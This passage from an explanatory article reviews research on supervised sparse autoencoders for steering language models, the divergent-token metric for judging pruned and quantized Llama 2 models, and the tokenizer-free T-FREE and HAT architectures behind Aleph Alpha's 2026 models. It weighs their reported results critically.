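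Adding labels to an existing autoencoder can also make its reconstructions worse. The paper reports a score on which 1 means that the language model predicts text as well from the reconstruction as from the original activation. Training on the privacy labels lowered this score from 0.991 to as low as 0.878, although the drop was small for toxicity and style. Worse reconstructions don't affect text steered with G-SAE, which never uses them, but they matter to anyone who wants to study the model through the autoencoder.

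### The need for labels

Both methods require someone to name the concept and label examples before training, so they can't detect a problem nobody has thought of. Härle and colleagues argue that other methods need the same labeled data after training, to find out which feature represents the concept. They acknowledge that labeling many concepts quickly becomes impractical, and suggest synthetic or partly automatic labels.

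*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a way to train features for a user-supplied list of concepts without labeled examples. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) proposed a score for features that also needs no labels, based on whether the inputs that activate a feature belong together. They tested it on image and image-text models.

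*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. The unreserved features in G-SAE could still be used for this, but the method's main advantage is with concepts the user already knows.

### Prediction and cause

A feature can predict a model's behavior without causing it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe a hypothetical model that stores the same number in two places but uses only the second. The first copy predicts the output perfectly, but editing it doesn't change the output.

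Guo and colleagues found large differences of this kind in ordinary sparse autoencoders for four language models. They switched off individual features and checked whether the correct answer became more or less likely. When switching off a feature had an effect, predictions based on how the features varied with the output got the direction right in only 17–35% of cases, partly because the study counted a prediction of no change as wrong. Estimates from gradients were right in 91–97% of cases.

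G-SAE's steering results are better evidence of cause than its detection accuracy, because steering tests what happens when the activation changes. The results show that moving along the decoder column can make text less toxic, but not that the model normally uses this direction when it produces toxic text, since a large enough shift along many directions would change the output.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, independently developed a similar method and tested it by swapping concepts. For example, when a question asked for a person's birth date, they activated the feature for the person's university and checked whether the answer changed to match. This worked in 94.8% of cases on GPT-2, a small older model, with six kinds of biographical fact. They consider swapping a stronger test than FMS, but caution that the match between features and concepts comes from the supervised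 training and may not reflect how the model itself organizes information, a caution that also applies to G-SAE.

### Comparison with prompting

Users can also steer a model through its prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with other steering methods in AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its answers. A judge model rates the concept, the fluency and whether the answer follows the instruction, each from 0 to 2, and a zero on any of them makes the combined score zero. Prompting scored 0.894 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, were good at detecting concepts but scored only 0.098 for steering.

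The result for probes is relevant to G-SAE because the label loss trains the reserved feature's encoder in much the same way as a probe. But G-SAE steers with the decoder column, which is trained to reconstruct activations, so it may avoid the problem. AxBench did not test SCAR or G-SAE, and Härle and colleagues did not use plain instructions as a baseline. Their main experiments used a base model, which is not specially trained to follow instructions.

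Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, showed that the choice of features explains part of the poor AxBench result. They matched the features of existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B to the topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, steering came close to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but fell short of prompting. The method keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it favors concepts that the autoencoder already represents well. A developer who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. G-SAE's reserved features are meant to solve this problem.

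## Model compression and language models without a tokenizer

AtMan reduced the memory needed for explanations. Deiseroth has also worked on making the models themselves more efficient, first by measuring the damage from compression and later by replacing the tokenizer.

### Why average scores can hide changes in the text

Compression simplifies a model's parameters, or weights. Pruning sets some of them to zero. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example as an 8-bit integer instead of a 16-bit floating-point number. Either method can change the model's output.

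Developers usually check for damage with perplexity, which they calculate from the model's average cross-entropy on a test text. For a text of $N$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\Big).$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 5 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between five equally likely tokens each time.

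When a model writes, however, the software often picks the most likely token at each step (greedy decoding). A small shift in probability usually doesn't affect this choice, but it can if the top two tokens are almost tied. Suppose a model continues "The invoice is due on" with "Monday, and the late fee is 50 euros", where each word, number and comma is one token. At the eighth token, the model gives "50" a probability of 0.48 and "15" a probability of 0.46. If compression swaps these two values and changes nothing else, the model writes the wrong fee, "15", even though the perplexity of the first eight tokens rises by only about 0.5%.

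To catch such changes, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023), in *Divergent Token Metrics*, proposed the first divergent token metric (FDT):

1. Let the original model continue a prompt by greedy decoding.
2. Run the compressed model once over the prompt and this continuation, and note its most likely token at each position.
3. Count the tokens before the first disagreement.

With $n$ for the length of the prompt, $y$ for the original model's text and $F'_{ij}$ for the compressed model's score for token $j$ after position $i$,

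$$\text{FDT} = \min\{\,i \ge n : \arg\max_j F'_{ij} \ne y_{i+1}\,\} - n.$$

The invoice example has an FDT of 7. A higher score is better, and if the models never differ, the score is the full length of the continuation. A related metric counts all the differences.

The paper proves that two models can have almost the same perplexity on a text and still disagree on every token if the top two tokens are nearly tied everywhere. That extreme case is unlikely, but a practical test found the same weakness in perplexity. The researchers removed 0.1% of the weights in one part of a model, choosing either the smallest weights or random ones. FDT could tell the two cases apart, while perplexity did no better than guessing.

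Perplexity is more informative when the test text is the original model's output. The compressed model's most likely token can differ from the original's only where the compressed model gives the original's token a probability of at most one half, and each such position adds at least $\log 2$ to the total cross-entropy. A perplexity of 1.07 on a continuation of 100 tokens therefore means that at most nine tokens differ.

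FDT measures closeness to the original model, not quality. It counts a harmless synonym as a divergence, just as it counts a wrong fee. It also assumes greedy decoding, although many chatbots choose tokens partly at random. Deiseroth and colleagues left other decoding methods to future work.

### Pruning and quantizing Llama 2

The researchers pruned the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 in eight rounds. In each round, they tested how soon the model's text diverged when a single weight matrix lost more of its smallest weights. They then pruned some matrices more than others, so that each caused about the same damage, and trained the model for 500 steps to recover.

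By the end, three quarters of the model's weights were zero. Of the 160 attention components, 40 had lost more than 90% of their weights, including 15 that had lost all of them. The table compares this method with pruning every component equally.

| Llama 2 13B | Mean FDT | Perplexity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 4.88 | 53.6 |
| 60% pruned, equally | 4.7 | 9.24 | 46.3 |
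| 60% pruned, using FDT | 7.9 | 6.24 | 48.9 |
| 75% pruned, equally | 3.5 | 13.51 | 41.7 |
| 75% pruned, using FDT | 5.5 | 8.10 | 46.3 |

Choosing components with FDT clearly helped, since the model with 75% of its weights removed did as well on benchmarks as the model with 60% removed evenly across components. The abstract describes this as "keeping SOTA performance" (state of the art), which is only reasonable in comparison with other heavily pruned models. Pruning lowered the benchmark average by seven points, and the pruned model's text typically diverged from the original's after five or six tokens.

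Outliers are the main difficulty in quantization. The simplest method, AbsMax, divides the range up to the largest value in a matrix into 127 equal steps. If the largest value is 0.5, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.098. If the matrix also contains a value of 50, each step is about 0.39 and the same weight becomes 0. An established method, LLM.int8(), avoids this by keeping the outliers in 16 bits.

Deiseroth and colleagues used FDT to find 150 components of Llama 2 7B that AbsMax could convert without special handling of outliers.

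| Llama 2 7B | Mean FDT | Perplexity | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 5.472 | 50.79 |
| LLM.int8(), all components | 36.1 | 5.505 | 50.81 |
| AbsMax, 150 chosen by perplexity | 46.3 | 5.500 | 50.72 |
| AbsMax, 150 chosen by FDT | 71.7 | 5.489 | 50.75 |

The comparison with LLM.int8() is uneven because the AbsMax models keep their remaining components in 16 bits. The last two rows are a fairer test, and choosing components by FDT delayed the first divergence there by about 25 tokens. However, components chosen by FDT are expected to do well on FDT, and the benchmark scores barely differ.

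According to the abstract, more than 80% of the parameters were converted, while the main text gives 80% of the components. The layers of Llama 2 7B contain 224 weight matrices, and 150 is only 67% of that total, so the researchers may have grouped some matrices together or counted by size.

### T-FREE: building embeddings from character triplets

T-FREE shrinks two parts of a language model before training, whereas compression shrinks a finished model. The two parts are the embedding table and the output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. Together they make up about 13% of the parameters in Llama 3 8B.

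A fixed vocabulary also suits some languages better than others. Aleph Alpha's *Breaking free of tokenizers* gives the example of "Bundeskanzler", which takes four tokens, while its English translation, "chancellor", takes one. The model processes every token, so the same content takes more computation in German.

Deiseroth, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *T-FREE*, replaced tokens with whole words and described each word by its overlapping character triplets, or "trigrams". With an underscore for the edge of a word, two related words break down like this:

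- "house": _ho, hou, ous, use, se_
- "houses": _ho, hou, ous, use, ses, es_

A fixed formula assigns each triplet to a few rows of a small table, and the model adds up these rows to get the word's embedding. Each word uses only a few of the table's rows, so the pattern is sparse. If each triplet has three rows, "house" uses 15 and "houses" uses 18, with 12 in common (ignoring chance overlaps). Their embeddings are therefore similar even before training, unlike those of "car" and "cars" in an ordinary vocabulary.

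Words with similar spellings don't always have similar meanings. "Mouse" shares three of its five triplets with "house", so the model has to learn to distinguish them. Some typing errors also remove most of the overlap. For example, "huose" shares only its last triplet with "house".

Deiseroth and colleagues cut the parameters in the embedding and output layers by more than 85%. In a model with the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the same cut would remove about 11% of all parameters. They described the scores on standard tasks as competitive and found significantly better transfer between languages. The better transfer is consistent with the design, which gives a word from a new language a usable pattern without any change to the table.

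But T-FREE did not fully remove the vocabulary. A pattern of rows doesn't contain the letters of a word, so the software has to match the model's output against a list of known words. The model can accept a word that isn't on the list as input, but it can't generate that word.

### HAT: reading and writing bytes

HAT, the hierarchical autoregressive transformer, removes this restriction by spelling out each word. Neitemeier, Deiseroth and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers*, built it from three transformers that they trained together:

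1. A simple rule splits the text into words at the spaces.
2. A small encoder reads the bytes of each word and turns them into one embedding. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and most English letters take one byte each.
3. A large backbone processes the sequence of word embeddings and predicts an embedding for the next word.
4. A small decoder turns this prediction into bytes, one at a time, until it produces a marker for the end of the word.
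5. The encoder reads the finished word, and the process repeats.

To add "down" to "The cat sat", for example, the decoder runs once for each letter and once for the marker, but the backbone only has to predict one word. This matters because almost all of the computation is in the backbone. For a document with $S$ bytes, $S_W$ words and $S_T$ tokens, the approximate costs of a tokenizer-based model and of HAT are

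$$C_{\text{tokenizer}} = S_T\,(P_{\text{backbone}} + P_{\text{head}}), \qquad C_{\text{HAT}} = S_W\,P_{\text{backbone}} + 2(S + S_W)\,P_{\text{byte}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the backbone, in the output layer (the head), or in the encoder and decoder, which are equally large. The English training text had only 0.69 words per token, so HAT could afford a larger backbone. For the same computation as a 7-billion-parameter tokenizer model, it had a backbone of 9.2 billion parameters and an encoder and decoder of 55 million each.

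With the same amount of computation, HAT and the tokenizer model scored about equally on 17 standard tasks, but HAT needed more memory for its weights. At the largest size, HAT scored 32.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against 32.6% for the tokenizer model. HAT did much better on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (43.1% against 25.6% on one version), and slightly worse on school science questions.

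HAT handled unusual spelling better than the tokenizer model. When the researchers changed prompts to capital letters, the tokenizer model lost three times as much accuracy as HAT. Given "The quick brwon", HAT continued with the fox and the lazy dog, while the tokenizer model produced "-out of the 1980s".

The researchers also trained both 3-billion-parameter models further on German text. HAT scored higher in German, kept more of its English ability and processed the text 1.9 times as fast. The comparison favored HAT because the other model's tokenizer vocabulary came from English text alone, and a company that planned to sell a German model would include German from the start.

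### The 2026 model family

*A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* compares HAT with Llama 3.1, which is a more realistic comparison. Aleph Alpha trained a 7-billion-parameter HAT model from scratch on nearly 4 trillion words, about a third of the text Meta used for Llama 3.1. Aleph Alpha also converted the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 to HAT.

To convert a Llama model, the developers removed its embedding table and output layer, kept the backbone, and added a new encoder and decoder. They trained only the new parts for the first 2,000 steps, so that these could learn to work with the backbone, and then trained everything together. They trained the 8B model this way on 134 billion words, and on another 20 billion to adapt it to long texts. The conversion reduced its size from 8.0 to 7.2 billion parameters.

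The table shows scores in percent, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions, ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains mathematical word problems.

| Test | HAT 7B, base | Converted 8B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, base | HAT 7B, assistant | Converted 8B, assistant | Llama 3.1 8B, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
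| MMLU | 66.5 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | 64.7 | 62.3 | 69.5 | 27.2 | 41.4 | 65.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 63.5 | 62.1 | 58.0 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| GSM8K | 61.2 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 71.0 |
| MMLU in German | 61.8 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 60.5 |
| ARC Challenge in German | 59.1 | 53.7 | 47.4 | 64.0 | 59.4 | 51.5 |

The base models beat Llama on most tests, which is especially impressive for the 7B model because it was trained on much less text. The assistants, however, trail Llama's assistant on English knowledge and mathematics, and the 7B model's TriviaQA score falls sharply. The form of the answers may explain some of that drop, because Tülu, another assistant built on Llama 3.1, scored only 24.7%.

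On MT-Bench, where a judge model compares two answers, the converted 8B assistant won 71% of its comparisons with Llama's assistant in English and 74% in German. The 70B version won about 63% against the newer Llama 3.3 70B in both languages, but scored only 36.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against Llama's 54.5%. Judge models tend to favor longer answers, so these wins don't make up for the weaker knowledge scores. Aleph Alpha calls the 70B model an experimental release.

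It is also unclear how much of the advantage in German comes from the architecture, because the converted models had extra training on carefully selected German text. They were compared with ordinary Llama, not with a Llama that had the same extra training but kept its original tokenizer.

These tests do not measure how far the models fulfill Aleph Alpha's promise of "sovereign" AI, and the two converted models still contain a backbone that Meta trained.

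### The German training data

Deiseroth's documented work on the 2026 models was on training data. Good text is much scarcer in German than in English. *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues, 2025), with Deiseroth as last and corresponding author, describes a German dataset built from filtered web pages and synthetic text. Burns and colleagues removed poor pages with fixed rules and with models trained to judge quality, and produced the synthetic text by having language models rewrite existing German pages. Hartel and Dürr, writing for Aleph Alpha, explain that the rewriting model needs good German but little knowledge of its own, and that rewriting shows the model being trained the same facts in different words without adding new ones. To test the dataset, Burns and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model similar to Llama and an 8-billion-parameter HAT model from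 scratch. Their data gave significantly better results on German benchmarks than FineWeb2, a large public web dataset, used alone. At 8 billion parameters, this held even after they added sources such as Wikipedia to FineWeb2. The gain with the Llama-style model suggests that the data help conventional models too, so the data could account for part of the German advantage in the table above.

### Text compression and speed

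HAT's clearest advantage is that its backbone handles more text at each position. On the German version of MMLU, HAT fits an average of 6.03 bytes into each position, compared with 3.33 for Llama 3.1, so its backbone processes about 45% fewer positions. On the English version, the figures are 5.18 and 4.28, which means about 17% fewer positions.

Aleph Alpha claimed in a blog post that HAT is 18% more efficient than a tokenizer model when generating English, and 200% more efficient in Finnish. Although HAT processes fewer positions, the company's own software serves it more slowly than a tokenizer model with the same amount of computation when handling many requests at once, according to the 2026 report.

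This happens because words differ in length. A server normally advances all requests in a batch by one token at a time. With HAT, one request may need the backbone for a new word while the bytes of a long word such as "Bundeskanzler" are still being generated for another. The server can wait until more requests are ready, which delays some users, or run the backbone for only a few of them, which wastes capacity. It also has to store separate intermediate results for bytes and words. Better software may reduce the problem, and the developers planned further work on it, but for now it could cancel out the savings from shorter sequences for a company with many simultaneous users.

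The developers did not optimize the models for programming or mathematics and did little testing in either area, although 18% of the training text was code. They also want further tests of whether HAT's robustness to spelling and its ability to learn new languages hold more widely.

### Does HAT still have a tokenizer?

Reviewers of the 2025 paper pointed out that splitting text by a rule is a form of tokenization. The 2026 report concedes that this is technically correct, since one could treat every possible string of bytes as a token. But an embedding table for all three-byte strings would need more than 16 million rows. HAT needs no such table because it calculates each embedding from the bytes.

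This seems a good solution for embeddings, but HAT still depends on a fixed rule for where words begin and end. Splitting at spaces works badly for Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, and for code. The 2026 models therefore use a more elaborate rule, based on the Unicode standard, that also separates mathematical symbols and splits names such as "FooBar" in two.

The choice of boundaries affects quality. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models, Neitemeier and colleagues replaced word boundaries with a cut after every eight bytes, and HAT's score on one version of LAMBADA fell from 64.6% to 57.3%.

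Pagnoni and colleagues' Byte Latent Transformer also runs a large backbone on groups of bytes, but it starts a new group where a small model's prediction of the next byte is uncertain. This lets it use more computation on difficult passages, whereas HAT gives every word one position, whether it is "the" or the name of a rare chemical. HAT's rule is simpler and needs no extra model. Both designs have difficulty serving many requests at once, and the 2026 report doesn't compare their quality.

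The design in *Byte Language Models* (2026) instead keeps every byte separate throughout the network. It therefore needs no word boundaries, but the network has to process several times as many positions as HAT's backbone. To limit the computation, only some of the model's parameters are active for each byte.
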